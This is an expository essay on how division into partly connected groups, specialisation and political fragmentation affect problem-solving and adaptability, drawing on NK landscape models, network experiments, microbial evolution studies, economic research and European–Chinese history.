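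Thornley's objection has less force here, because people in this world do care about variety. If getting what one wants is part of wellbeing, variety benefits them, and the total view would count that benefit. But a planner who could design minds, and who wanted only the largest total wellbeing, would find it easier to make people who don't care about variety and give them all the best life.

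## Do divided groups find better solutions?

Hanson's foraging analogy depends on the factual claim that creatures joined by a few short ropes find more food than a crowd that stays together. Division slows the spread of a good idea, but it may also give other groups time to find something better before that idea reaches them. Researchers have modelled this trade-off for decades and tested it on microbes and people, with mixed results.

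### Landscapes with many peaks

Biologists picture all possible designs for an organism as points on a landscape. Neighbouring points differ by one change, and the height of a point shows how well that design works. A population that keeps improvements and rejects harmful changes climbs until it reaches a local peak, where no single change helps. On a smooth landscape the only peak is the best design, but a rugged landscape has many peaks, and small improvements can lead to a low one.

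Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues proposed the standard model of ruggedness, the NK model, in the late 1980s. *N* is the number of traits, each of which has two possible states, and *K* is the number of other traits that affect each trait's contribution to fitness. If *K* is 0, a population can improve each trait separately and the landscape is smooth. Norms in a society probably affect each other. For example, a rule that leaves all the land to the eldest son may work well where younger sons can find work in towns and badly where they can't.

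At the other extreme, every trait affects every other, so changing one gives the design a new random score. A design is then a peak if it scores higher than all *N* of its neighbours. Since any of these *N* + 1 designs is equally likely to be the best, the chance is 1/(*N* + 1). There are 2^*N* designs in total, so the expected number of peaks, as *Local Optima Networks* (2014) gives it, is

2^*N* / (*N* + 1)

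With ten traits, that is 1,024/11, or about 93 peaks.

Suppose a design has ten traits, each trait contributes a random amount between 0 and 1, and the design's score is the average of these contributions. A design picked at random scores 0.50 on average, a typical peak about 0.65 and the best design of all about 0.79. A united population that climbs to one peak therefore scores about 0.65 on average, if it is equally likely to get stuck on any peak. If ten isolated groups each climb to a random peak, the best of them scores about 0.73 on average. But the average group still scores only about 0.65, so most people gain nothing from the division until they can copy the best group.

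Landscapes have fewer peaks when fewer traits affect each other. *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016) describes a landscape with 16 traits, each affected by five others, that had 296 peaks. The formula gives about 3,855 peaks when all 16 traits affect each other. The paper also describes the "complexity catastrophe", in which local peaks become hardly better than random designs as the number of traits grows. With 1,000 traits that all interact, a typical peak scores about 0.53, so gradual improvement achieves almost nothing.

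The NK model is popular with researchers who study organisations, but nobody has measured *N* or *K* for a society. The model shows that division can help if ways of living form a rugged landscape, but it can't show whether they form one.

### Learning slowly and listening less

March's article on exploration and exploitation also includes a simulation of an organisation trying to learn 30 facts. The organisation has an official view on each fact, and its 50 members have their own opinions. Members gradually adopt the official views, while the official views move towards the opinions of members who have more of the facts right than the organisation does.

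March found that the organisation ended up knowing more if its members adopted the official view slowly. Fast learners adopt the official view before it has had time to improve, which removes the disagreements that could have improved it. Suppose a member disagrees with an official view that stays the same. If the member has a 10% chance of adopting it in each period, the disagreement has a 59% chance of lasting five periods. If the chance of adopting it is 90%, the disagreement has a one in 100,000 chance of lasting that long. Moderate staff turnover also helped. New recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but what they knew was less likely to duplicate the official view.

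David Lazer and Allan Friedman's *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007) applied a similar idea to networks, simulating 100 people searching an NK landscape with 20 traits, each affected by five others. In every round, each person copied the best solution among their contacts if it was better than their own. Otherwise, they tried a small change and kept it if it helped.

When everyone could see everyone else, the group improved fastest at first but soon converged on a single decent solution, leaving nothing different to copy. When people formed a line and could see only their immediate neighbours, a solution took 99 rounds to travel from one end to the other. The line improved more slowly at first but ended with a better solution, because distant parts of it had reached different peaks. On a smooth landscape, both arrangements eventually reached the same peak.

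The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a problem like the two-option trial described earlier, except that each scientist decides which option to test. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) discusses the cause of stomach ulcers. Some doctors suspected bacteria, but most researchers dropped the idea after a 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients mistakenly reported finding none. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the bacterial theory in the 1980s, and it turned out to be correct for most ulcers.

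In Zollman's models, scientists who hear about fewer of their colleagues' results are slower to agree but more likely to agree on the truth. A misleading result reaches only part of the community, so someone keeps testing the better option long enough to correct the mistake. Stubborn initial opinions have a similar effect, but if scientists are both stubborn and poorly connected, they may disagree for far too long.

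In a simplified case, an old treatment works exactly half the time. Ten scientists each try a new one on 1,000 patients and give up on it if it works less than half the time. If they pool their results, they all base their decisions on the same 10,000 patients.

| True success rate of the new treatment | Chance that one scientist working alone gives up | Chance that all ten give up, working alone | Chance that all ten give up, after pooling |
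|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | 0.04% | 42% |
| 51% | 25% | about 1 in a million | 2.2% |
| 52% | 10% | less than 1 in 10 billion | 0.003% |

When the new treatment is only slightly better, pooling does little to reveal this and makes it likely that everyone gives up on it together. When the difference is larger, pooling leads almost everyone to the right answer, whereas a tenth of the scientists working alone would still be wrong.

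Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) tested Zollman's result over a much wider range of cases in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* They found that sparse communication improves reliability only in a narrow range, where the problem is hard because there are few scientists, little data and a small difference between the options. Elsewhere, well-connected scientists are about as reliable and reach agreement sooner. This weakens any general claim that scientists should talk to each other less, but it doesn't affect Lazer and Friedman's result, which depends on the problem having many peaks rather than on misleading data.

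### Bacteria that did better with restricted migration

Nahum (2013), in *Enhancing Evolution*, tested the effect of division on the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and published the results with colleagues in 2015. Each population lived in a plate of 96 wells. Every 12 hours the researchers moved a fortieth of each well's contents into fresh food, and each well had a one-in-three chance of also receiving bacteria from one other well. These migrants could come only from the four adjacent wells in half the populations, and from any well on the plate in the rest.

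Both halves had the same amount of migration, so only its pattern differed. A successful mutation could reach any well in one step under unrestricted migration, but needed at least ten steps to reach the farthest well under restricted migration (the edges of the plate counted as adjacent).

The experiment ran for 36 transfers over 18 days, or about 190 generations if each well regrew fully between transfers. After 12 transfers, the populations with restricted migration were less fit than the others, measured by how well sampled bacteria grew in competition with their common ancestor. After 36 transfers they were fitter, a reversal Nahum calls the tortoise-hare pattern. They had also accumulated more mutations, which suggests they had reached peaks farther from the starting point.

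Computer simulations on NK landscapes produced the same pattern. Each simulated population had 96 groups of 1,000 organisms, and each organism had 15 traits. On a smooth landscape, restricting migration only slowed adaptation. When the effect of each trait depended on four or more others, the populations with restricted migration ended up fitter. The match with the bacteria is good evidence that their landscape was rugged, although the experiment had only five bacterial populations of each kind.

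### Yeast that did worse

*Population subdivision and adaptation in asexual populations of Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (Kryazhimskiy, Rice and Desai, 2012) found the opposite in budding yeast. Among 976 populations evolved with different degrees of subdivision, the more divided ones adapted more slowly. Even the fittest groups within divided populations were, on average, no fitter than the well-mixed populations, so isolation did not generally produce a better design that other groups could copy later.

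Nahum offers several explanations. The yeast may not have had enough time, as Kryazhimskiy and colleagues also acknowledge. That explanation isn't very convincing by itself, because the yeast evolved for about 550 generations, nearly three times as long as the bacteria. The landscape might instead have been smooth, or had many peaks of similar height, so that it didn't matter which one a population climbed.

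The starting point may matter most. Kryazhimskiy and colleagues used yeast that had already adapted to the laboratory and kept it in standard conditions. Nahum's bacteria carried several harmful mutations and lived with a low dose of an antibiotic, which may have put many different peaks within reach. To check this, Nahum ran further simulations on a rugged landscape from four kinds of starting point. Restricted migration helped populations that began with a random design or with one so bad that any change would improve it. It made no lasting difference to populations that had already evolved for a while or that began with a design in the top 1%.

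If societies work the same way, division would help most after a large disruption, when old institutions no longer function and several very different replacements are possible. A society whose institutions already suit its circumstances would gain little. The comparison between the two organisms can't confirm this, because the experiments also differed in how they varied migration. Kryazhimskiy and colleagues changed the amount, while Nahum and colleagues kept the amount constant and changed where the migrants came from.

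### What most microbes do

Nahum has written that the several peaks in one bacterium's fitness landscape imply that other living things evolve on landscapes with several peaks too. Direct measurements are mixed. When researchers built every combination of a small set of mutations and measured how well each one grew, some found several peaks and others found only one.

Chakraborty (2024), in *The impact of spatial network topologies on the adaptive evolution of Pseudomonas*, reviewed experiments that compared divided or spatially structured microbes with well-mixed ones. Division slowed adaptation in nine of eleven, made no difference in one and helped only in Nahum's. Some of these experiments, including one that lasted 24 hours and another that lasted 40 generations, were too short for populations that adapted slowly at first to catch up. But in one experiment, microbes that grew on a solid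 surface were still behind after 900 generations, so short experiments can't explain all the failures. Growth on a solid surface also changes how food reaches the cells, so several of the comparisons isolate the effect of division less well than Nahum's.

The shape of the connections may also matter. *Accelerated evolution in networked metapopulations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* describes an experiment with groups of four bacterial populations. Some groups formed a star, in which three outer populations exchanged migrants only with a central one. In the others, all four exchanged migrants with each other. Over about 100 generations of exposure to a low antibiotic dose, the stars adapted up to 1.5 times as fast as the fully connected groups when the populations were small, but the shape made no difference to the speed when they were large.

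The researchers think the stars did better because they lost fewer rare improvements and because those improvements competed less with each other. A new mutation begins in a single cell and can easily vanish by chance. By a standard approximation, one that raises growth by 5% dies out about 90% of the time. In a star, a mutation can become common in one outer population, build up in the centre and spread from there. The stars don't seem to have searched more widely, since small stars were more likely than small well-mixed groups to arrive at the same mutations as each other.

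A useful practice known to only a few people in a small society might disappear in a similar way. Partial separation could then help by protecting existing improvements, even on a smooth landscape. This benefit would be smaller in a large society with many innovators.

### People who could see each other's answers

Unlike Lazer and Friedman's simulated people, real people don't have to copy the best answer they can see. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people play an online game in which they drilled for oil on a hidden map. In every network, each player saw the choices and earnings of three others, but in some networks information could travel between players in fewer steps.

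Groups with these shorter paths did better, even though Mason and Watts had designed the map with features thought to favour slower networks. They attribute the difference to how individual players chose between exploring and copying. Those choices depended on the players' network and on how much better one peak was than another, which the simple copying rule leaves out. The game also lasted only 15 rounds. Lazer and Friedman's line was behind in the early rounds of their simulation too, so the game is stronger evidence about short searches than about long ones.

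Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) found in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation Within Groups* that partly dividing a group can help it reach better solutions. Players in a computer game combined ingredients to make a remedy, which they could improve along different routes. The most advanced remedies required combining products from separate routes. In fully connected groups, everyone copied the most successful player, so the whole group followed one route. Partially connected groups of the same size explored more routes and produced complex remedies that no fully connected group made.

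Derex and Boyd built a game that rewards players for combining discoveries, so their result shows what division can do when inventions combine earlier ones, but not how many real inventions do. Their partly connected groups also needed contact, because completely isolated players could have followed different routes but couldn't have combined what they found.

Groups can also alternate between working apart and sharing answers. In *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence* (2018), Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer asked groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Members of some groups saw each other's answers all the time, some never did, and some did only occasionally. Groups in constant contact produced good answers on average, but groups without contact were more likely to find the shortest route. Groups with occasional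 contact did well on both measures. They improved most in the rounds when members saw each other's answers after working apart.

This suggests that a civilisation might not need permanent borders to benefit from division. Communities could test their own ideas for a time and then compare results. But they would then have to separate again, which is easy in a laboratory but may be very hard once people have moved, married and traded across the old boundaries.

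### What small tasks leave out

Players in these games knew their goal and saw their scores at once, which is rarely true of people who try out a new marriage norm. If the members of a successful culture can't persuade their neighbours that it has succeeded, the divided groups each keep their own solution, and the average solution never becomes as good as the best.

Copying is also much easier in a game. Lazer and Friedman's simulated people copied a better solution all at once, but real societies usually borrow one practice at a time. A society on a local peak, where any single change makes things worse, would lose from adopting one practice of a better neighbour, even if adopting the whole set would help. Division helps most on rugged landscapes, where piecemeal borrowing works worst. On a smooth landscape, societies can borrow each improvement separately, but division adds little to the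 search.

People could avoid this problem by moving to the better society, or by founding a new community that copied all its practices. Engineers do something similar with computer programs that evolve solutions to a problem. The biologist William Bossert proposed in 1967 that such programs should divide their trial solutions into separate groups. According to Nahum, later programs used this method to find better electronic circuits, trading models and schedules. Unlike a society, a program can copy a complete solution perfectly and discard the failures without doing harm.

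Divided groups may also take too long to pull ahead. Nobody knows how to convert a bacterial experiment into human history, but if each of Nahum's 12-hour cycles stood for a human generation of 30 years, the divided population would still be behind after 360 years and would be ahead after 1,080. A united rival could conquer or absorb it in the meantime. The experiments didn't test this risk, because each population had its own plate and never had to compete with the others.

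A changing environment may also provide some of the benefits of division. In another part of *Enhancing Evolution*, Nahum explains that a new environment can turn a peak into a slope, so that selection moves the whole population off it. When the old conditions return, the population may climb a higher peak than before. Nahum's simulations with digital organisms showed that change improves adaptation in some circumstances. A united civilisation that occasionally faced new conditions might therefore escape some poor solutions without dividing, if it survived each change and its people were willing to give up what had worked before.

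## Does specialisation make a society harder to change?

People may be less willing to give up a way of doing things that has worked if each has spent years learning one narrow part of it. Specialists produce more than generalists but depend more on each other, so a society that gains from specialisation may adjust less easily when conditions change. Economists have studied the gains for centuries, but there is less evidence for a loss of flexibility, and much of it comes from fossils, factory towns and mathematical models.

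### What stops people from specialising further

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits how far people can divide their work. A porter could find full-time work only in a large town, while in the Scottish Highlands every farmer had to be butcher, baker and brewer for his own family. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994) argues that in modern economies the cost of coordinating specialists usually sets a tighter limit. In a large team, people have more reason to shirk, more chances to hold out for a bigger share and more ways to misunderstand each other. Most paediatricians, for example, don't specialise in a single childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several such doctors to find out.

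In their model, a product needs a whole range of tasks, and a team of *n* people divides the tasks equally. Net output per person is

*A* *H*^γ *n*^θ − *C*(*n*)

where *H* is general knowledge, γ measures how much that knowledge helps, θ measures how much time spent learning a task improves performance, and *C*(*n*) is the coordination cost per person. Suppose that *A* *H*^γ is 20, θ is 0.5 and *C*(*n*) is simply *n*. The best team then has 100 members. In a market of 50 people, Smith's limit would apply and everyone would join one team. In a market of 1,000, coordination costs would keep teams to 100. If those costs halved, the best size would rise to 400. If growing knowledge raised the 20 to 30, it would rise to 225.

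Growth in knowledge helps to explain why specialisation has kept increasing. Probably no more than 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% in the United States when Becker and Murphy wrote.

People also specialise because nobody can inherit knowledge. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) points out that every inventor is born knowing almost nothing and has to learn what earlier inventors found. As knowledge accumulates, inventors can study for longer or learn a narrower part of it. The microprocessor began as one engineer's idea, but he and his first colleague didn't know how to turn it into a working chip and needed a third person who did.

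Jones looked for this pattern in US patents. Between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Solo inventors became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between patents, and the age at first invention rose by about 0.66 years per decade. That age was nearly the same across fields, about 29, but inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge worked in larger teams and switched fields less. Jones argues that people would avoid a field that took much longer to enter for the same reward, so they specialise more in fields where there is more to learn.

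The figures on switching cover only inventors who patented again within three years, and the ages come from a sample that wasn't random. Both still fit the theory well. The claim that the burden of knowledge also slows progress is more disputed. A forum post, *Against the burden of knowledge*, argues that badly designed scientific institutions, or barriers between an idea and a finished product, could explain why research yields less than it used to.

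### Countries that specialise as they grow rich

In *Stages of Diversification*, Imbs and Wacziarg (2003) found that as countries grow richer, they first spread their economic activity more evenly across sectors and then, fairly late, begin to concentrate it again. If specialisation made societies rigid, the richest countries might therefore be in the most danger.

Later tests have weakened the second half of this pattern, the return to specialisation at high incomes. In *Stages of Diversification Revisited*, Bahar, Bustos and Yıldırım reproduced the original result and then examined exports from up to 177 countries. When they left out countries rich in natural resources, concentration fell with income and then levelled off. The apparent return to specialisation had come from some of the world's richest countries, which export mostly oil or gas. The return was also much weaker when they used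 nearly 5,000 product categories instead of broad sectors, because rich countries make many different products within each sector. The few countries that rose from below-median to high income showed no clear pattern, except that their exports became more sophisticated.

Assem, Gatti and Lederman (2024), in *Stages of Diversification Redux*, still found the U-shape in 57 years of data, but it came mainly from differences between rich and poor countries and much less from changes within individual countries over time. So there is little reason to expect a country's economy to narrow just because the country grows richer. Its workers can keep specialising while the country makes as many kinds of product as before.

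### Cities and counties that specialised

Cities specialise more often than countries do, and economists disagree about whether this helps them. Some think firms learn most from others in the same industry, as chip-makers do in Silicon Valley. The urban writer Jane Jacobs thought the most important ideas come from other industries. She contrasted Manchester, which specialised in textiles and eventually declined, with Birmingham, which had many trades and later flourished.

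In *Growth in Cities*, Glaeser, Kallal and colleagues (1991) tested these theories on the six largest industries in each of 170 US cities between 1956 and 1987. An industry's employment grew more slowly in cities where it was already unusually prominent, and faster where the rest of the city's economy was more varied. For instance, metal production grew rapidly in Savannah, which had little of it, and declined in Fresno, which had a lot.

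This supports Jacobs, but an industry that is unusually large in one city may shrink there for other reasons, such as rising productivity. Later studies have not settled the question. *Which Agglomeration Externalities Matter Most and Why?* (de Groot, Poot and Smit, 2016) reviewed 73 articles that built on this work and found that their results differed enormously, with some signs that journals preferred certain findings. An earlier analysis, *Agglomeration externalities, innovation and regional growth* (de Groot, Poot and Smit, 2008), found that variety matters in high-tech industries, and that studies with newer data tend to find benefits from both variety and specialisation.

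Comparisons between cities can't easily separate the effects of variety from its causes. Fiszbein (2017), in *Agricultural Diversity, Structural Change and Long-run Development*, got round this by using climate, which determines how many crops can grow well in a place. Across 1,821 US counties, greater farm variety in 1860 had no significant effect on development at the time. It helped during the industrialisation that followed, when counties with more varied farming produced more patents, more kinds of manufacturing and more workers in new occupations. An increase of one standard deviation in 1860 farm variety raised population density in 2000 by 73% and income per person by 6%. The timing suggests that variety mattered most when the economy had to change, although climate could have affected these counties in ways the statistical controls missed.

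The clearest case of specialisation blocking change comes from China, where the Soviet Union helped build 149 large modern factories across 98 counties in the 1950s. Planners avoided places that enemy bombers could reach, so *Industrial clusters in the long run* (Heblich, Seror and colleagues, 2026) could compare counties that were equally suitable for factories but differed in their exposure to attack. The counties with factories were 80% more productive than the others in 1982 but 20% less productive by 2010.

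The factories were still doing well. The problem was the firms around them, many of which supplied the factories or used their products. These firms had little reason to innovate, and there were few openings for new industries. People who might have started businesses increasingly did so elsewhere. Heblich and colleagues found that other explanations, including pollution, local politics and state ownership, could not account for the decline. Studies of industrial investment in other countries have found more lasting benefits, but most of them followed places for a shorter time or looked at remote areas.

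The county's entrepreneurs moved elsewhere in China, so the country did not lose them. If an entire civilisation had organised itself around a few activities, they would have had nowhere else to go.

### A specialist, a generalist and a bad year

Even a society that could retrain its people eventually might not survive long enough to do so. Suppose that a specialist multiplies its resources by 1.5 in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth year conditions change and it keeps only 5% of them. A generalist multiplies its resources by 1.10 every year. The specialist's average yearly multiplier is

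0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 1.355

which looks far better. But resources multiply from year to year, so long-run growth depends on the geometric average:

1.5^0.9 × 0.05^0.1 ≈ 1.07

After a century with ten bad years, the specialist has about 690 times what it started with, and the generalist has about 13,800 times. Specialists have a higher average because a few lucky ones escape most of the bad years and grow extremely rich.

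This result depends heavily on how often the bad years come. If they came once in twelve years rather than once in ten, the specialist would grow by a factor of about 1.13 a year and overtake the generalist. Nobody can estimate the frequency of rare disasters that precisely for a real society, so people could easily choose the wrong strategy without making any obvious mistake.

A society could also use more than one strategy. It could combine both types, pooling and redistributing their resources after each year, or it could contain many different specialists whose bad years come at different times.

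| Arrangement | Long-run growth factor per year |
|---|---|
| One kind of specialist | 1.07 |
| Generalists only | 1.10 |
| Two-thirds specialists and one-third generalists, who pool their resources | 1.21 |
| Ten kinds of specialist with independent bad years, who pool their resources | 1.35 |

Ten kinds of specialist do far better than generalists, as long as their bad years are independent and those having good years help the others rebuild. If one event ruined all ten at once, growth would fall back to 1.07. The danger therefore comes more from different jobs all depending on the same conditions than from workers being narrow.

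Competition may not keep a population prepared for rare conditions. *Asymmetric Evolvability Leads to Specialization without Trade-Offs* describes how a population can specialise even when doing well in one environment doesn't make it do worse in another. Selection acts only weakly on performance in rare conditions, so performance there may improve more slowly. Similarly, in most years a firm that cuts its emergency stocks looks better run than its rivals.

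### Whether specialised species are dead ends

Biologists have long suspected that specialised species are evolutionary dead ends, meaning that they die out more often, produce fewer new species or rarely become generalists again. A panda that eats only bamboo, for example, would probably starve if the bamboo disappeared. But specialists also have less competition for their food, and they can split into several species as they adapt to slightly different conditions.

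Day, Hua and Bromham (2016), in *Is specialization an evolutionary dead end?*, examined ten groups of species using reconstructed family trees. In two of them, plants that rely on particular pollinators and flies that live on particular hosts, specialisation was associated with slower diversification or a shorter-lived trait. In most of the others, the pattern was no different from what they would expect if specialisation had no effect. This counts against a general law that specialisation is a dead end, though a family tree of living species contains limited information about those that died out.

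Results for microbes conflict even more. *Generalist species drive microbial dispersion and evolution* reports that generalists formed new species 19 times as fast as specialists. *Ecological and evolutionary processes involved in shaping microbial habitat generalists and specialists* reports that, among microbes in city parks, specialists formed new species faster and died out less. A third study, *Niche breadth specialization impacts ecological and evolutionary adaptation following environmental change*, found no difference between the two groups. The first two studies used a statistical model called BiSSE. Daniel Rabosky and Emma Goldberg showed in 2015 that this model often finds an effect for traits that have none, which may explain the conflicting results.

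Fossils record extinctions more directly. *Are specialists at risk under environmental change?* (Colles, Liow and Prinzing, 2009) reviewed the fossil studies. Ten of 16 studies indicated that specialised species may not last as long, and four of six indicated that they survive major extinctions less often. Studies that observed specialisation directly often disagreed with those that inferred it from other evidence.

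Newer work suggests that a group's geographic range may matter more for its survival than how specialised it is. Malanoski and colleagues (2024), in *Climate change is an important predictor of extinction risk on macroevolutionary timescales*, studied marine invertebrates over the past 485 million years. Physics Today's *Estimating the extinction risk from climate change* explains that groups able to live in a wider range of temperatures tended to last longer, but geographic range was the strongest predictor. The size of the climate change had a separate effect, so a large enough change could eliminate groups that had survived earlier ones. The Field Museum (2023) describes research on the ancestors and relatives of mammals, which found that the survivors of mass extinctions were less generic than scientists had assumed.

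Some species combine specialisation with variety. According to Phys.org's *Researchers show that generalist species are 'jack of all trades and masters of all'* (2022), the palaeontologist Larisa DeSantis and her colleagues found plant-eating mammals whose individuals each had a specialised diet, while the species as a whole ate many things. Such a species resembles the society with ten kinds of specialist, except that the animals don't pool their food.

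### The law of evolutionary potential

In *Evolution and Culture* (1960), edited by Marshall Sahlins and Elman Service, anthropologists made a similar claim about societies, which they called the "law of evolutionary potential". It states that the more specialised and better adapted a form is at one stage of evolution, the less likely it is to reach the next. A society could therefore thrive for centuries and still be unlikely to make the next major advance, which would more often come from a less developed neighbour with less to give up.

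Egyptian scribes, for example, trained for years to use hundreds of signs and kept their system for some three thousand years. Speakers of a Semitic language, who had no such system to protect, borrowed some of the signs and developed the first alphabet.

The economist Thorstein Veblen suggested in 1915 how an industrial leader could get stuck with old equipment. British railways used small coal wagons, which he thought inefficient. Larger ones would have needed different track, sidings and loading equipment, so nobody could profitably change the wagons alone. Germany industrialised later and could choose parts that fitted together. Veblen's explanation is a good one, but his example may be wrong. The economic historian Va Nee Van Vleck argued in 1997 that small wagons suited Britain's many small coal deliveries and saved on road transport.

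The idea that specialisation makes a society harder to change has weak support as a general law. The Chinese counties show that success in one activity can make the next one harder, and the American counties show that a varied economy can help in a period of change. But most of the richest countries of 1900 are still rich, and most of the poorest never overtook them. A less specialised society may have more room to change but lack the schools, savings or government to do it. Testing the law also requires a way to measure specialisation before the outcome is known. Otherwise, anyone can label a society "too specialised" because it fell behind, or "adaptable" because it kept its lead.

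### Designs that are safe against the wrong things

Designers can also make a system fragile by protecting it too well against familiar problems. The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle (1999) called this *highly optimised tolerance*. They imagined a forest in which sparks fall often in some places and rarely in others. An owner who wants the most timber will cut many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. Most fires then stay small, but a spark that lands where firebreaks are few can burn a huge area.

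For example, suppose a society has 11 units of protection to divide between two dangers, A and B, and A is 100 times as likely as B. If a danger strikes, the loss is 1 divided by the protection against it. Expected loss is lowest when the society divides its protection in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which gives 10 units to A and 1 to B.

| Protection against A and B | Expected loss, if A is the common danger | Expected loss, if B becomes the common danger |
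|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 5.5 and 5.5 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The optimised society loses 40% less than the evenly protected one while conditions stay the same, but more than five times as much after they change.

Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer (2002) showed that designers can avoid much of this fragility if they are even somewhat averse to large losses. In the two-danger example, a designer who minimises the expected square of the loss would give about 9 units to A and 2 to B. The expected loss would rise by only 5%, but the loss from danger B would fall by nearly half. So optimisation leads to extreme fragility only when designers care solely about the average loss. Even a cautious designer can protect only against dangers that someone has thought of. Societies also have many designers with conflicting aims, so the forest is a loose analogy.

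The ecologist Robert Ulanowicz tried to measure the balance between efficiency and spare capacity directly. He started with flows of food or energy through an ecosystem. If *t*ᵢⱼ is the share of the total flow that goes from *i* to *j*, *t*ᵢ is everything that leaves *i*, and *t*ⱼ is everything that enters *j*, then he defines

*C* = −Σ *t*ᵢⱼ ln *t*ᵢⱼ and *A* = Σ *t*ᵢⱼ ln(*t*ᵢⱼ / *t*ᵢ*t*ⱼ)

*C* measures the total variety of the flows, and *A* measures how much of that variety consists of fixed, efficient routes. The rest is redundancy, the alternative routes that a system can use when one fails. The ratio α = *A*/*C* runs from 0 to 1.

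Four farms could supply four towns with equal amounts of grain in several ways. If each farm supplies a different town, α is 1, and one town gets nothing when its farm fails. If every farm supplies every town equally, α is 0, and each town loses only a quarter of its grain when a farm fails, but the region has to maintain 16 routes instead of four. If two farms supply two of the towns equally and the other two farms do the same for the other two towns, α is 1/3 and there are eight routes.

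Ulanowicz measured a system's robustness as −α ln α, which is zero at both extremes and highest when α is about 0.37. The grouped farms come very close to this peak. But the peak's position depends on the formula he chose, and another formula with zeros at both ends could put it almost anywhere. With Sally Goerner, Bernard Lietaer and Rocio Gomez (2009), he adjusted the formula to fit the range in which real ecosystems seemed to lie, which moved the peak to 0.46. Ecosystems may cluster there for reasons unrelated to survival, and the value of α also depends on whether a researcher counts, say, all fish as one group or as twenty. The measure is useful for comparing two versions of the same network, but it gives no good reason to think that an economy should aim for a particular value of α.

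### If any skill can be copied

These arguments assume that skills are slow to learn and impossible to transfer, which is why people specialise and why they find it hard to change jobs. That assumption would not hold for AI systems or copied minds that could learn a skill once and copy it.

In Becker and Murphy's model, this could either end the division of labour or extend it. If an AI can master every task almost at once, extra time spent on a single task brings little benefit. In the earlier example, reducing θ from 0.5 to 0.1 shrinks the best team from 100 members to about two. But AI could also lower coordination costs. If they fell by nine-tenths and θ stayed at 0.5, the best team would have 10,000 members. With both changes, it would have about 28. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger, and that could vary between industries.

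An experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble suggests that AI could reduce specialisation, at least among people who use it. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 professionals to develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, that difference largely disappeared, and people working alone did about as well as pairs without AI. The tasks were short, however, and people who can produce a good plan in another field may still be unable to tell when the AI has made a serious mistake.

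In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs model an economy in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass hard problems to experts. In the model, basic AI that can work independently takes over routine work and pushes people towards specialised problem-solving. More advanced AI takes over the hard problems and pushes people back towards routine work. Human specialisation could therefore rise for a time and then fall.

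If skills were easy to acquire, a specialist could retrain quickly and lose much less in a bad year. If it kept half its resources instead of 5%, its long-run growth factor would rise from 1.07 to about 1.34 a year, well above the generalist's 1.10. A civilisation could then specialise more and stay flexible, provided whatever caused the bad year didn't also destroy the computers and power stations that the AI systems needed.

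Skills are only part of what makes a society hard to change. It may also have buildings and laws that suit the old activity, and people who profit from it. The firms around China's Soviet-built factories could have learned new trades over several decades, but they had steady customers and little reason to try. Cheap AI skills would have made it easier for them to change but given them no more reason to, although newcomers with the same skills might have competed with them sooner.

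## Did political division speed up progress?

Newcomers who threaten an established industry may have to start abroad if their government protects it. For most of the past 1,500 years, Europeans had many other countries to choose from, while people in China often lived under a single government. Historians and economists have long suspected that this difference helps explain why modern science and industry began in Europe. The comparison is the closest thing to a test of how political division affects whole societies.

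### One empire or many states

Around 2,000 years ago, the Roman Empire and Han China each used taxes to pay for a professional bureaucracy and a standing army. Both empires later collapsed. The Sui dynasty reunited China in the sixth century, but nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire in western Europe.

The historian Walter Scheidel (2020), in *Escape from Rome*, argues that Europe's failure to rebuild an empire like Rome's made the modern world possible. Other scholars credit Europe's institutions, its colonies and overseas trade, or its culture of knowledge. Scheidel accepts that all of these contributed, but thinks they grew out of rivalry between and within European states.

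The economist Mark Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, explains how political division could have sped up progress. The Roman tax system gradually disappeared in western Europe, so kings had to bargain with their nobles. Cities and the Church held power too, which left room for parliaments and independent towns. Rivalry also kept expensive projects going. In the early fifteenth century, China's Ming court sent out great fleets at enormous cost, then stopped when opinion at court changed. There was no rival Chinese state to continue the voyages, whereas European rulers kept sending ships because their competitors did.

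### Many governments and one community of scholars

Division also made new ideas hard to suppress, as the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment* (2017), which draws on his book *A Culture of Growth*. The Jesuits wanted to suppress the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, but they couldn't do so north of the Alps. Authors could avoid the censors by publishing abroad, or move there if they had to. Rulers also competed for famous scholars. In 1666 the Florentine mathematician Vincenzo Viviani had offers from the kings of France and Poland, so his own Grand Duke made him court mathematician.

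Suppose each government has an 80% chance of suppressing a new theory. Under a single government, the theory has a 20% chance of surviving. With ten governments that decide independently, it has an 89% chance of surviving in at least one of them. If all ten follow the decision of the same church, the chance falls back to 20%.

A theory that survives in one small state does little good if nobody elsewhere hears of it. Mokyr therefore stresses the Republic of Letters, a network of scholars across Europe who read and judged each other's work. They gave credit to whoever announced a discovery first, so secrecy did little for a scholar's reputation. A scholar who worked for a minor duke could reach readers across the continent. With separate authorities but a shared discussion, Europe resembled the partly connected groups that did best in some laboratory experiments.

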